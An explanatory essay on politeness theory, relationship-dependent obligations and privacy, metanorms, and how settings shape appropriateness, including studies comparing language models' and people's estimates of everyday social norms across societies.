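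That reply was also passive-aggressive by design, so the false friendship may not have been what people disliked. The experiment is better evidence about hints, where it suggests that the most polite wording is not always the most appropriate. Brown and Levinson rank a hint as more polite than a formal apology, but when the robot has to refuse to reveal someone's pay code, a vague "What a thing to say" leaves the person asking unsure whether it has refused.

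### When the role fixes the form

The speaker described so far is a strategist who weighs a threat and picks words to reduce it. The Japanese linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide argue that this description fits English much better than Japanese.

Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, pointed to sentences that threaten nobody as evidence that politeness does more than soften threats. Telling someone that today is Saturday imposes nothing on them, yet a Japanese speaker has to end the sentence with *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, in rising order of formality, depending on who is listening.

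Matsumoto also discussed *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which people say when they are introduced. It literally means "please treat me favourably", and it is polite even though it imposes on the hearer. She concluded that such phrases acknowledge the two people's relative positions and have little to do with the hearer's wish to be left alone. Brown and Levinson call that wish negative face, and Matsumoto considered it foreign to Japanese culture.

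Ide drew a more general distinction between *discernment* and *volition*. Discernment, or *wakimae* in Japanese, means choosing the form that people's ranks and roles call for. Volition means choosing a strategy, such as joking or seeking agreement, to get a message across more smoothly. In 1986 she and several colleagues argued that polite speech relies mainly on discernment in Japanese and on volition in American English. For example, a Japanese employee would use formal verb endings with a manager whether asking for a week off or remarking on the rain.

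Pizziconi agrees that Brown and Levinson pay too little attention to fixed norms and too much to calculation, but she denies that negative face is foreign to Japanese speakers. She cites the linguist Akio Kamio, who showed that Japanese speakers soften intrusive remarks much as English speakers do. An English speaker may say "I don't think John's plan is good" instead of "John's plan is not good". A Japanese speaker can turn a statement that someone is overexcited into a question.

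The fixed forms also leave speakers some freedom. In a 1982 paper, Ide herself observed that people use honorifics to show a temporary feeling of distance, or "to protect ourselves from others". Honorifics used this way convey the same coldness as being too formal with a friend. French, German and Italian also make speakers choose, in their case between a familiar and a formal word for "you". A classic study by Roger Brown and Albert Gilman explained these choices by power and solidarity, which are closely related to *P* and *D*.

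A distinction that Ide and her colleagues drew in 1986 helps reconcile the two sides. They wrote that discernment sets a speaker's minimum obligations, while volition covers the changes a speaker may make to them. On that reading, the employee's role fixes the verb ending, and the size of the favour decides how much apology and explanation to add. The formula could then correctly predict the apology but not the verb ending. The Saturday example would still show that not all politeness is a response to a threat.

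### Urgency and authority

The formula has no term for urgency. Someone who sees a pan on fire shouts "get the lid!" even at a stranger, and nobody thinks it rude. Brown and Levinson treat such cases separately because both people can see that speed matters more than face.

Lockshin and Williams, in *We Need to Start Thinking Ahead*, measured how far milder pressure changes the way people talk. They recorded 18 students in six three-player games of Pandemic, a board game in which the players cooperate to cure four diseases before these spread too far. The players in each group had no prior connection, so social distance was high for everyone. The researchers varied or tracked three other things:

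- **Potential for harm.** The team was close to losing, or had not yet contained a new outbreak.
- **Authority.** The player whose turn it was had the final say over the move.
- **Time pressure.** Half the groups had 90 seconds to discuss and carry out each turn's actions.

They then classified 5,642 utterances. An utterance counted as *direct* if it contained no stock indirect form such as "can you build one there?", *brief* if it was in the shortest third in its game, and *polite* if it contained thanks, deference, an apology, a compliment or "please".

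| | Direct | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| No potential for harm | 37.0% | 33.5% |
| Potential for harm | 43.6% | 26.5% |
| No time pressure | 38.0% | 32.2% |
| Time pressure | 43.8% | 27.2% |

Time pressure and the threat of harm each made players more direct and less polite. Neither had a detectable effect on brevity, probably because length depends mostly on what a person is saying, and "okay" is short in any circumstances. When both pressures were present, players were more polite if they were speaking to the person in authority. The variables interacted, as they did for Holtgraves and Yang.

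The shifts are modest. More than half of the utterances stayed indirect even when the team was close to losing, which suggests that urgency sometimes outweighed the norm but did not cancel it. A real emergency, such as a fire, might well cancel it, but losing a board game harms nobody. The players' authority also differs from a manager's because it lasts for only one turn.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The analysis appears to treat all 5,642 utterances as independent, although they came from 18 people who were influencing one another. Only three groups played with the timer, so one unusually blunt group could account for much of the timer's apparent effect.

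Lockshin and Williams wanted to apply their results to robots that work alongside people. An earlier system ranked the norms separately for each type of situation, such as a military mission or an emergency at home. They object that urgency varies within a mission, so a robot should respond to the urgency itself. They acknowledge that their own figures can't yet guide a robot. Polite utterances were in the minority under every condition, so a robot that always did what was most likely would never be polite.

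## What friends, colleagues and strangers owe and may tell each other

A relationship affects both how a request should be worded and whether the other person may refuse it. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, give the example of someone who could easily feed a hungry person and doesn't. Most people would blame a mother who did this to her child, however politely she refused, but they wouldn't normally blame a restaurant owner who did it to a customer who hadn't paid.

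Relationships also affect what people may say. The cross-cultural study *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* cites earlier findings that people tolerate cruel remarks about their weight from their parents but consider the same remarks taboo from colleagues.

### Returning six eggs

The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed in 1992 that people everywhere build their relationships from four basic models. Suppose someone runs out of eggs while baking, gets six from another person and returns six the next morning. The verdicts in the table are invented and based on ordinary judgment.

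| Model | How people keep track | Returning six eggs the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | nobody counts who gave what | to a parent: hurtful |
| Authority ranking | by rank, with privileges for those above and sometimes a duty to protect those below | to a chief who feeds his followers: presumptuous |
| Equality matching | contributions should balance | to a neighbour: right |
| Market pricing | by price | to a shop: useless, since the shop wants money |

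The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished *exchange* relationships from *communal* ones. In an exchange relationship, such as one between business partners, each side keeps track of the benefits it has given and received. In a communal relationship, such as one between close friends, each side keeps track of the other's needs and tries to meet them. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* similarly distinguishes the care that close friends expect of each other from the tit-for-tat reciprocity that can be enough for strangers.

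Prompt repayment is correct in an exchange relationship because it settles a debt. In a communal relationship there is no debt to settle, so a parent whose child returns six borrowed eggs may conclude that the child would rather not depend on them. Returning the eggs has the same effect as being too formal with a friend.

A friend can repay a favour quickly without giving offence, though. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) quotes a story by the philosopher Peter Railton about Martha, a traveller stranded overnight in Dallas. Her old friend Kim offers her a bed and a lift, and Martha insists on taking Kim out to dinner. She has repaid the favour within hours, and nobody minds. If she had handed Kim the price of a hotel room instead, Kim would probably have been offended. Dinner gives the friends an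 evening together and doesn't have to match the value of the bed.

Friends take turns buying drinks in a pub, which is equality matching, so friendship is not purely communal. Friends seem to keep count of small, regular treats but not of help they give when one of them is in need.

### What people expect of each relationship

Earp and colleagues measured these expectations and tested whether they predict moral judgments. They used four *cooperative functions*, which are ways for two people to solve a recurring problem. *Care* is help that doesn't depend on getting something back. *Reciprocity* coordinates people of equal standing, and *hierarchy* coordinates people of unequal standing. *Mating* covers sex and finding a partner.

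First, 423 Americans, representative of the country in age, race and gender, rated how far each of 20 relationships should serve each function. Positive scores mean it should, and negative scores mean it shouldn't. The table gives the average scores for three of the relationships. The paper's overall average for romantic partners, 64.6, implies their score for hierarchy.

| | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
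|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic partners | 92 | 85 | −14 | 95 |
| Housemates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |

People disagreed most about hierarchy. For housemates, the average was −4 but the standard deviation was 63, so many participants thought one housemate should have authority over another and many thought the opposite.

When the researchers grouped the relationships by similarity, strangers fell into the same group as housemates and as customers and sellers, while siblings were in another group with extended family. Housemates may therefore owe each other the same kind of thing as strangers do, such as a fair return, even though they know each other far better.

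For the second study, 15 judges picked out everyday acts that typically weaken one of the functions. For example, they considered seeing someone cry and walking away a clear failure of care. A new group of 1,320 Americans then rated how wrong 12 such acts were. Each person imagined all 12 within one of ten relationships and heard nothing about cooperative functions. If the theory is right, walking away should seem worse in relationships where people expect more care.

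The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgments. On their own, expectations explained 30% of the variation in average wrongness ratings, and how likely each act was in real life explained 8%. The headline figure of 63% comes from a model that included both, along with how far each act's damage was confined to one function.

Earp and colleagues conclude that their measure explains these judgments far better than mere social convention does, but the comparison doesn't quite show that. Ratings of an act's likelihood capture what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations and leave out what people think others would disapprove of. The result rules out the idea that people condemn acts simply for being rare, but it doesn't show that the acts broke moral rules rather than conventional ones.

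The researchers also tested three rival explanations: how closely two people are related by blood, how close they are socially, and how much they affect each other's lives. None of the three predicted the judgments. A model that included relational expectations explained 69% of the variation, while a model that included any one of the rivals explained 44%. Most of that 44% probably came from other variables in the models, since the figure was the same for all three rivals and none of them had predicted the judgments.

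The comparison somewhat favored the relational model, which had four scores per relationship, one for each function, while each rival appears to have had only one. Closeness might have done better if the researchers had let it matter more for failures of care than for disobedience. Even so, obligation seems to differ from permission to touch, which rose steadily with the emotional bond. An employee owes obedience to a manager but not to a best friend, and no single scale from stranger to intimate can account for that.

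The theory failed for reciprocity. Pairs of relationships that differed more in how much care people expected also differed more in how people judged failures of care (a correlation of 0.50), but for reciprocity the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Earp and colleagues suspect that they had combined two things, tit-for-tat repayment and mutual attention to needs. This would explain why housemates and romantic partners have nearly the same reciprocity score. A housemate can fail at reciprocity by never paying back the electricity money, and a partner by never noticing that the other is exhausted. Tit-for-tat repayment, such as returning the eggs, can also undermine mutual attention to needs.

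In *Author Correction*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024) revised several of the original figures, including these correlations, and reversed one finding, though they say the main conclusions stand. The corrected finding is that people judged an act more harshly when it damaged several functions at once. The paper had first reported harsher judgments when the act damaged only one.

All the participants were American, and other societies probably expect different things. The 2021 paper cites research in which people in Mysore, India, expected care from a wider circle, including strangers, than people in New Haven did. In another study, American wives thought a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, and Egyptian wives thought the reverse.

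### Who may hear a medical fact

What people may tell each other also depends on their roles. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, calls her account of this *contextual integrity*. She argues that we have to judge each transfer of information by the norms of its situation, since we can't sort facts into private and public ones. Whether a transfer fits those norms depends on five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes from sender to recipient.

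Suppose Maya has told Tom, a friend who works in the same office, that she has epilepsy, and asked him to keep it to himself. One morning she has a seizure at work and can't speak. Tom is the sender, Maya is the subject, and the information is her diagnosis, which Tom was told in confidence. Only the recipient changes in the table.

| Recipient | Should Tom tell them? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The paramedic | yes | needs it to treat her |
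| Their manager | no, only that she is ill | could use it in decisions about her job |
| A colleague at the next desk | no | is curious, but has no use for it |
| A visitor in the corridor | no | has no connection with her |

The paramedic is as much a stranger to Maya as the visitor is, and the colleague may have known her for ten years. Tom may tell the paramedic private things about Maya because of the paramedic's role, just as a doctor may touch a patient because of the doctor's role, but he may tell only what the role requires. He should mention the epilepsy and any medicine Maya takes, but not what she told him about her divorce.

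Tom has still passed on something he promised to keep secret. If Maya's request didn't cover emergencies, he hasn't broken his promise. Even if it did, her safety outweighs the promise, and he should tell her afterwards what he said and to whom.

Maya can also change what Tom may tell others. If she had said "tell the office if it ever happens", Tom could tell the manager. If she had told the whole team herself, he would have nothing left to keep secret.

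The type of information can matter as much as the recipient. In Railton's story, Martha gets up early and helps herself to food from Kim's fridge, but it doesn't occur to her to read the diaries on the shelf. Their friendship lets her take the food but doesn't give her a right to Kim's private thoughts.

Tom can use Nissenbaum's five parameters to work out which facts to check, but to reach a verdict he also needs to know the norms of medicine, offices and friendship. People who disagree about how much a manager is entitled to know will still disagree after filling in all five parameters.

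### Who may object

If Tom tells the manager anyway, the people who find out have to decide whether to say something to him. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), including Bicchieri, studied *metanorms*, which are expectations about how people react to a broken norm.

The researchers took 450 everyday situations from Reddit, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. They asked 871 Americans what an observer would do and should do. The observer was either a close tie (family or a close friend), a weak tie (a coworker, acquaintance or distant friend) or a stranger to the person who had broken the norm. The table gives two of the responses.

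| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the person |
|---|---|---|
| Close tie | 22% | 35% |
| Weak tie | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

People expected strangers to do the least, but not because strangers care less. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 47% of the emotions they attributed to close ties and 65% of those they attributed to strangers. Shame, guilt and embarrassment fell from 39% for close ties to about 20% for strangers. A sister who hears what Tom did may feel partly responsible for him and confront him in private, while a stranger may be disgusted but would feel that it was none of their business.

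Participants considered only 78% of the situations socially inappropriate, so some observers may have done nothing because they saw nothing wrong. That can't explain the difference between close ties and strangers, because the situations were the same for both.

Rai and colleagues asked six language models the same questions. Three were leading commercial models at the time (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5), and three were smaller models that anyone can download. The models predicted too much punishment, and the smaller ones overestimated gossip by weak ties by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models tended to switch from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

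Gossip is also a form of disclosure, and people expected observers to gossip more often than they approved of it.

The models also did worse as the observer became less familiar. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model predicts punishments that people don't expect or misses ones that they do. The average score for predicting what observers would do fell from 0.8 for close ties to 0.48 for strangers. The paper elsewhere gives the close-ties figure as 0.69, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. F1 scores also tend to be lower for rarer events, and strangers rarely punish.

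Rai and colleagues infer that language models lack the idea that a person's right to object depends on their relationship to the offender. That inference is too strong, because the three commercial models and one of the smaller ones had picked up part of the pattern. They shifted towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger. The human ratings used for comparison are also imperfect. Some situations had only three raters, and the researchers note that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If so, the models, which predicted harsher reactions than the raters did, overestimate real reactions by even more than the comparison shows.

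### Is "friend" a role or a private arrangement?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues appear to reject the idea that norms vary with relationships. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), they write that norms "are not sensitive to personal relationships between individuals".

The claim follows from how Leibo and colleagues define a norm. In their theory, a *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because there is a precedent for it. Its scope is *narrow* if it holds only within a family or a circle of friends, and *generic* if it holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. An act is *normative* when a convention of generic scope leads people to approve of it or to disapprove of the alternative. Much of that approval and disapproval comes from outsiders who don't know the history between the two people involved, so Leibo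 and colleagues conclude that this history can't be part of the norm.

Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the papers' own examples. The 2026 paper, citing Earp and colleagues, says that a joke about one's own family may be acceptable when the same joke about a friend's family is offensive. The 2024 paper says that people may hug friends and relatives but not strangers. So the claim must be about the details of a particular friendship, not the fact that two people are friends.

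One way to tell these apart is to ask whether an outsider who knew only that two people were friends could reach the same verdict. For many obligations, the outsider could. Participants in Earp's second study knew only a label for the people they were judging, such as "close friends" or "housemates", yet their judgments followed expectations that a different group had reported. "Friend" is therefore a generic role, much like "boss", and a norm for friends can be stated without referring to anyone in particular.

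Some permissions can't be worked out from general roles such as "friend" or "employee". Leibo and colleagues (2024) describe two friends who trade insults that both understand as jokes, and a manager who lets an employee leave early on Fridays to collect a child from school. They argue that as two people get to know each other, their shared history increasingly determines what is appropriate between them, and their general roles matter less.

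Buying drinks in a pub involves both a role and a history. The custom of taking turns is generic, but whose turn it is depends on who paid last. An outsider can't know that, but once they learn that Ann has bought the last three rounds, they will think Ben should buy the next. What the norm requires depends on what the two friends have done, just as how much distance people should keep depends on their relationship. Similarly, Maya sets the terms of her instructions to Tom privately, but anyone who heard about them would expect him to keep to them.

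Leibo and colleagues are therefore right that a large group of people maintains such norms and that no pair of friends can rewrite them. But what the norms require may still depend on facts about the pair.

Some conventions are private. One author of the 2024 paper grew up in a family that expected everyone to wash their hands on coming home. No general rule among outsiders required this. Leibo and colleagues would not call it a norm, because they reserve the word for constraints that also bind strangers. It would be a norm if the word meant any expectation that a group shares, so this part of the dispute is about how to define "norm".

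Private and generic standards can also conflict. Someone who overhears the two friends insulting each other may be shocked, then relax on learning that they are joking. In that case the generic norm has an exception for friends who both enjoy it. If the joke is a racial slur, the listener may still object, even if both friends are happy with it. On the 2024 paper's account, an act can be appropriate within a friendship but inappropriate by the wider society's standards.

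Tom can destroy his friendship with Maya in an afternoon, and with it his permission to tease her or turn up unannounced. But changing what people in general think friends owe each other would take many people acting together.

Leibo and colleagues hold that disapproval from people outside a relationship keeps a norm in force, but the survey by Rai and colleagues found that most people expect a stranger who sees a violation to do nothing. This finding can still fit the theory, which counts a frown or a remark to a third person as disapproval, because strangers might do that much. But if Tom betrays Maya's secret, the people most likely to confront him are his own friends and family. The rule against betraying a friend may be generic, even though people who know the offender do much of the enforcing.

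## How the setting changes what is appropriate

Two friends who insult each other for fun in a pub will usually stop at a funeral. Their relationship is the same in both places, so the difference must come from the occasion.

### From cue to conduct

Suppose Leila arrives late at a ceremony and sees people in dark clothes sitting in rows, facing a coffin. These cues match funerals she remembers, so she classifies the ceremony as a funeral. She then recalls a *script*, a stored outline of what usually happens at a funeral and who does what. In this script, mourners sit quietly, stand when others stand, and offer condolences afterwards. The script leads her to expect that the others will keep quiet and will mind if she doesn't. On Bicchieri's account, Leila's preference for following the norm depends on these two expectations, so she switches off her phone.

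Roger Schank and Robert Abelson popularised the idea of scripts in their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* to explain how people follow stories that leave most things out. If a man orders soup and later leaves a tip, readers assume that he ate the soup. Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner tested the idea in *Scripts in Memory for Text* (1979). Students largely agreed on the steps of familiar activities, such as eating in a restaurant. After reading stories about such activities, people often "remembered" steps that the stories had left out.

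Scripts contain roles as well as steps. Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose that people act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one. The priest at the funeral Leila attends sees the same coffin as she does, but his role is to stand up and speak.

Leila could go wrong at any step. She might not notice the coffin, or she might mistake a lively wake for a party. Even if she identifies the situation correctly, she might ignore the norm because the mourners around her are chatting and checking their phones.

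If this account is right, researchers should be able to change what people do by changing a cue, even if everyone's possible gains and losses stay the same.

### Litter on the ground

Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren tested this using litter in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990). Drivers returning to a parking garage found a handbill under their windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. The researchers had either cleaned the garage or covered it in litter. On the way to the car, each driver passed an assistant who either dropped a handbill or just walked by. The table shows how many drivers littered.

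| Garage | Assistant walks by | Assistant drops a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Littered | 32% | 54% |

In one experiment, drivers littered more in a dirty garage than in a clean one. Seeing an assistant drop a handbill made them litter more in the dirty garage but less in the clean one. The researchers suggest that the falling handbill drew drivers' attention to the floor, where they could see how common littering was.

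The fall from 14% to 6% reflected only a few drivers, so the researchers looked for the same effect at an amusement park. There, 18% of visitors littered on a spotless path, 10% on a path with one piece of litter, and around 40% on a path with eight or more pieces.

One rival explanation is that another handbill does less damage in a garage that is already filthy, so people would litter more there even if they expected the same of others. This probably accounts for some of the difference between the garages, but not for the result at the amusement park, where people littered less on a path with one piece of litter than on a clean one.

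Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg extended the finding in *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008). They attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley in Groningen, the Netherlands. When the alley wall was clean, 33% of cyclists dropped the flyer, compared with 69% when it had graffiti on it. Graffiti may suggest that people there ignore rules in general, or that nobody is watching, but it doesn't show how many people litter, so the study is not a direct replication.

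### One game with two names

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross changed only a label, rather than something physical like a littered floor. Participants played the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

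In one experiment, American students played a game with identical rules and payments, but the experimenter called it the Community Game for half of them and the Wall Street Game for the other half. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, and only about one-third in the Wall Street Game. Dormitory advisers had picked out the students they thought most likely to cooperate or defect, but the expected cooperators did not cooperate detectably more than the expected defectors. The name had a similar effect in a second experiment, with Israeli trainee pilots.

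Calling the game the Community Game rather than the Stock Market Game might have made people want to be kind, or it might have changed what they expected the other player to do. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Social Framing Effects* (2012). They again found more cooperation under the Community Game name, but the difference disappeared when only one player had a choice to make, and also when the players moved in turn.

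This counts against the idea that the word "community" simply makes people kinder, because a kinder person would cooperate in those versions too. It fits Bicchieri's idea of conditional preferences well. Many people will cooperate if they expect the other player to, and the name helps them guess whether the other player will.

Anna Dreber and colleagues found something consistent with this in *Do People Care about Social Context?* (2013). Changing the labels had no reliable effect in a dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result. The dictator doesn't need to predict what the other person will do, but might still wonder what that person would disapprove of. The labels therefore seem to work mainly through *empirical* expectations, at least in games between anonymous strangers.

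### Rating every behaviour in every setting

These experiments each compare a few versions of one situation. To find out how settings change judgements more generally, researchers ask people to rate many behaviours in many settings. The researcher names the setting, so a respondent who reads "laughing at a funeral" doesn't have to notice the coffin or work out what kind of event it is. The ratings therefore measure only what people think is fitting once they know what kind of occasion it is.

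Richard Price and Dennis Bouffard made the first well-known grid of this kind in 1974. According to *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023), students kept a detailed diary for a day, and Price and Bouffard extracted 15 acts from the diaries, including eating, kissing, belching and sleeping. American college students then rated how appropriate each act was in 15 situations. Most of the variation in their ratings came from the behaviours and the situations, and much less from differences between raters, which suggests that the students were mostly reporting a shared norm.

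In their 2023 survey, Eriksson and colleagues expanded the grid to 37 behaviours and asked a broader group of Americans. They dropped sleeping because sleepers are not conscious. On a scale of appropriateness from 0 to 9, fighting averaged 0.71 across all settings, shouting 2.83, laughing 6.82 and waving to a friend 7.11. Participants considered laughing almost as loud as shouting, but much more pleasant and much less aggressive. The researchers argue that people weigh a behaviour's nuisance to others against the pleasure it gives the person doing it.

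Doing a jigsaw puzzle averaged only 3.00 for appropriateness across the settings, although participants considered it quiet, peaceful and fairly pleasant. It takes up space, so it is presumably fine in a dormitory lounge but out of place in a lift. Price and Bouffard treated the average as a feature of the behaviour itself, but jigsaws would probably have scored higher if the list of settings had included more living rooms and fewer job interviews.

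### Separating the behaviour, the setting and the interaction

A behaviour may get a low rating in a setting because people frown on it almost everywhere, because the setting is strict about almost everything, or because the behaviour is wrong for that setting in particular. Statisticians call the third case an *interaction*. The scores below are invented and use the same scale from 0 to 9.

| | Party | Funeral | Average |
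|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Crying | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The averages are nearly useless here. They show that laughing is slightly less appropriate than crying, and that a funeral is slightly stricter than a party. Laughing is 0.5 below the overall average of 5 and parties are 0.5 above it, so someone who knew only the averages would predict 5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 for laughing at a party. The actual score is 8, so the interaction is 3. As a formula:

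interaction = rating − behaviour's average − setting's average + overall average

The interaction is 8 − 4.5 − 5.5 + 5 = 3 for laughing at a party and 3 − 5.5 − 5.5 + 5 = −3 for crying at a party. At a funeral, the interactions are −3 for laughing and 3 for crying. Together, the four interactions account for 95% of the variation in the table.

Suppose that talking scores 8 in a park and 4 in a library, while shouting scores 5 in the park and 1 in the library. The setting matters a lot, since both behaviours score four points lower in the library, but every interaction is zero because the drop is the same for both. A visitor who knew how strict libraries are and how much worse shouting is than talking could work out all four scores without knowing anything specific about shouting in libraries.

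Both examples are context-sensitive in the broad sense, because what is appropriate depends on the place. The interaction measures a more demanding kind of context-sensitivity, in which the setting changes how behaviours compare with one another. A newcomer can't handle that by being more careful in strict places. Someone who neither laughed nor cried would be dull at the party and might seem cold at the funeral.

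### Fifteen behaviours, ten settings and 90 societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms used a smaller grid than the American survey but covered far more societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings by 25,422 people in 90 societies, collected in 2023 and 2024. The grid combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, flirting and using a mobile phone, with ten settings, such as a bus, a library and a job interview. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

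People also chose whether someone who disapproved of the act would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues then calculated how much of each concern was not explained by the behaviour alone. The figure was 9% for vulgarity, 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for senselessness.

Setting changes whether an act is appropriate partly because it largely determines who is there to be bothered and whether the act has any point. Laughing out loud disturbs people in a library, and reading a newspaper seems pointless at the cinema. Whether people see an act as vulgar, however, depends mostly on the act itself.

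After the researchers subtracted each behaviour's average, the remaining scores correlated very strongly, at −0.95, with the combined concerns about inconsiderateness and lacking sense. But those scores combine the setting's average with the interaction, so the high correlation could partly reflect how strict each setting is overall. In the invented table, laughing at a funeral is 3.5 points below laughing's average, of which 0.5 comes from the strictness of funerals and 3 from the interaction.

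The correlation also results partly from how the concerns were measured. Participants could answer that nobody would disapprove, and each concern score was a share of all answers, so acts that everyone accepts had to score low on every concern.

Societies ranked the 150 combinations in a similar order. Combinations that people rated as more common also tended to be rated as more appropriate, with a correlation of 0.84 between the average ratings. The correlation can't show which causes which.

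The differences between societies were relatively small but followed a pattern. The researchers measured how far each society put individuals' welfare and freedom ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. For example, they asked whether someone who must choose should cause another person pain or be disloyal to their own kin. Societies that favoured the individual were more permissive overall, but stricter about acts that would bother others in a particular setting.

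Norms changed little in the 22 societies where the researchers could compare their main sample with a survey from 2000 to 2003. On a scale with a range of five points, appropriateness ratings rose by 0.56 for crying and 0.48 for listening to music on headphones, and fell by 0.34 for flirting.

The samples were far from representative. More than half of the participants were students, and each society's score for a combination was based on between 1 and 217 ratings. The combinations also leave out the relationship between the people involved, so "kissing in a public park" could describe a married couple or two people who met an hour ago. The survey included five contexts describing the person acting or the bystanders, but the researchers left these for a later paper.

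### Predicting American ratings

Many of the same Swedish researchers have tested whether language models, which learn from text, can predict such ratings. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 American scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings. There were also 555 participants, who each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 to 9.

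The researchers asked GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI released in early 2025, to estimate the average American rating. They asked five times for each scenario and averaged the answers. The estimates explained 89% of the variation in people's average ratings. They were typically 0.68 points from those averages, closer than any of the 555 participants came. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, as participants had to, GPT-4.5 still came closer than 553 of them.

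But GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating, while each person gave their own view. Suppose half of a group rates kissing at the cinema 3 and the other half rates it 7. The average is 5, so a predictor that answers 5 is exactly right, while everyone in the group is two points away. That gap reflects their disagreement about kissing, not a misjudgment of the norm.

Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely estimating a shared standard. That is plausible for reading in class but less so for behaviour that people argue about. A later study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), gave 320 people the harder task of estimating the population's average. Six language models still clearly beat the average person, so the difference in tasks does not explain away the result.

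People often gave extreme answers even when they were supposed to estimate an average. But their mistakes differed, so averaging many people's estimates made the result much more accurate. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging several models' estimates helped little. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked better than using either alone.

The 89% is also weaker evidence of context-sensitivity than it may seem. A model could explain some of the variation using only general facts, such as that fighting is bad almost everywhere and that a job interview is stricter than a park. Such facts would explain all of the variation in the park and library example, but only 5% in the party and funeral example. A sharper test would calculate the interaction for each scenario from people's ratings and from the model's, and compare the two.

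Some of the largest errors suggest that such a test would be worth running. The table compares people's averages with estimates from GPT-4.5 and three models released later in 2025.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
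| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture, while the models' answers fit someone reading a novel during the service. Nobody asked the participants what they had imagined, but the explanation is reasonable. If it is right, the difficulty lies in working out what the act is before applying a norm to it, since "reading" covers both. Not all models trained on text underrate reading in church; GPT-5 rated it too high.

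Their explanation for mumbling is weaker. They propose that mumbling is generally bad but is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, and that the models missed this exception. In the 2023 survey, which appears to be the source of these ratings, mumbling averaged 4.58 across all settings and 4.00 in the cinema, so the cinema didn't make it more acceptable. The cinema may have lowered the rating for mumbling less than it lowered the ratings for other behaviours, which would be a positive interaction, but checking that requires the average rating for the cinema.

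All three later models also did better than at least 98% of the participants. GPT-5 explained more of the variation than GPT-4.5 did (91%), but its typical error was larger, at 0.81 points. This is possible because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings, so a model that put every rating two points too low would still correlate perfectly with people's answers. Across all 555 scenarios, the four models' errors tended to go in the same direction, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60.

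### The same test in 90 societies

Americans can misjudge how appropriate it is to read in church in their own country. Someone who moves abroad also needs to know how the norms there differ. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested language models' knowledge of such differences in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, published in September 2026. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for the 150 combinations in the Global Study.

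On average, the models predicted differences between societies that were only 43% to 49% as large as those the survey found. Some of the surveyed difference is due to chance, because a few dozen people do not represent a society exactly. Allowing for this raised the figures to between 47% and 54%.

The models were also poor at identifying *which* societies were more permissive about a given act. For each combination, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey results across societies. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correcting for random variation in both the survey and the models' answers raised the range only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

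These results and the success on American norms can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. The invented example below uses the Global Study's scale, from −2.5 to 2.5.

| | Society A | Society B | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking at a party | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Kissing in a park | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Arguing at a funeral | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.8 |

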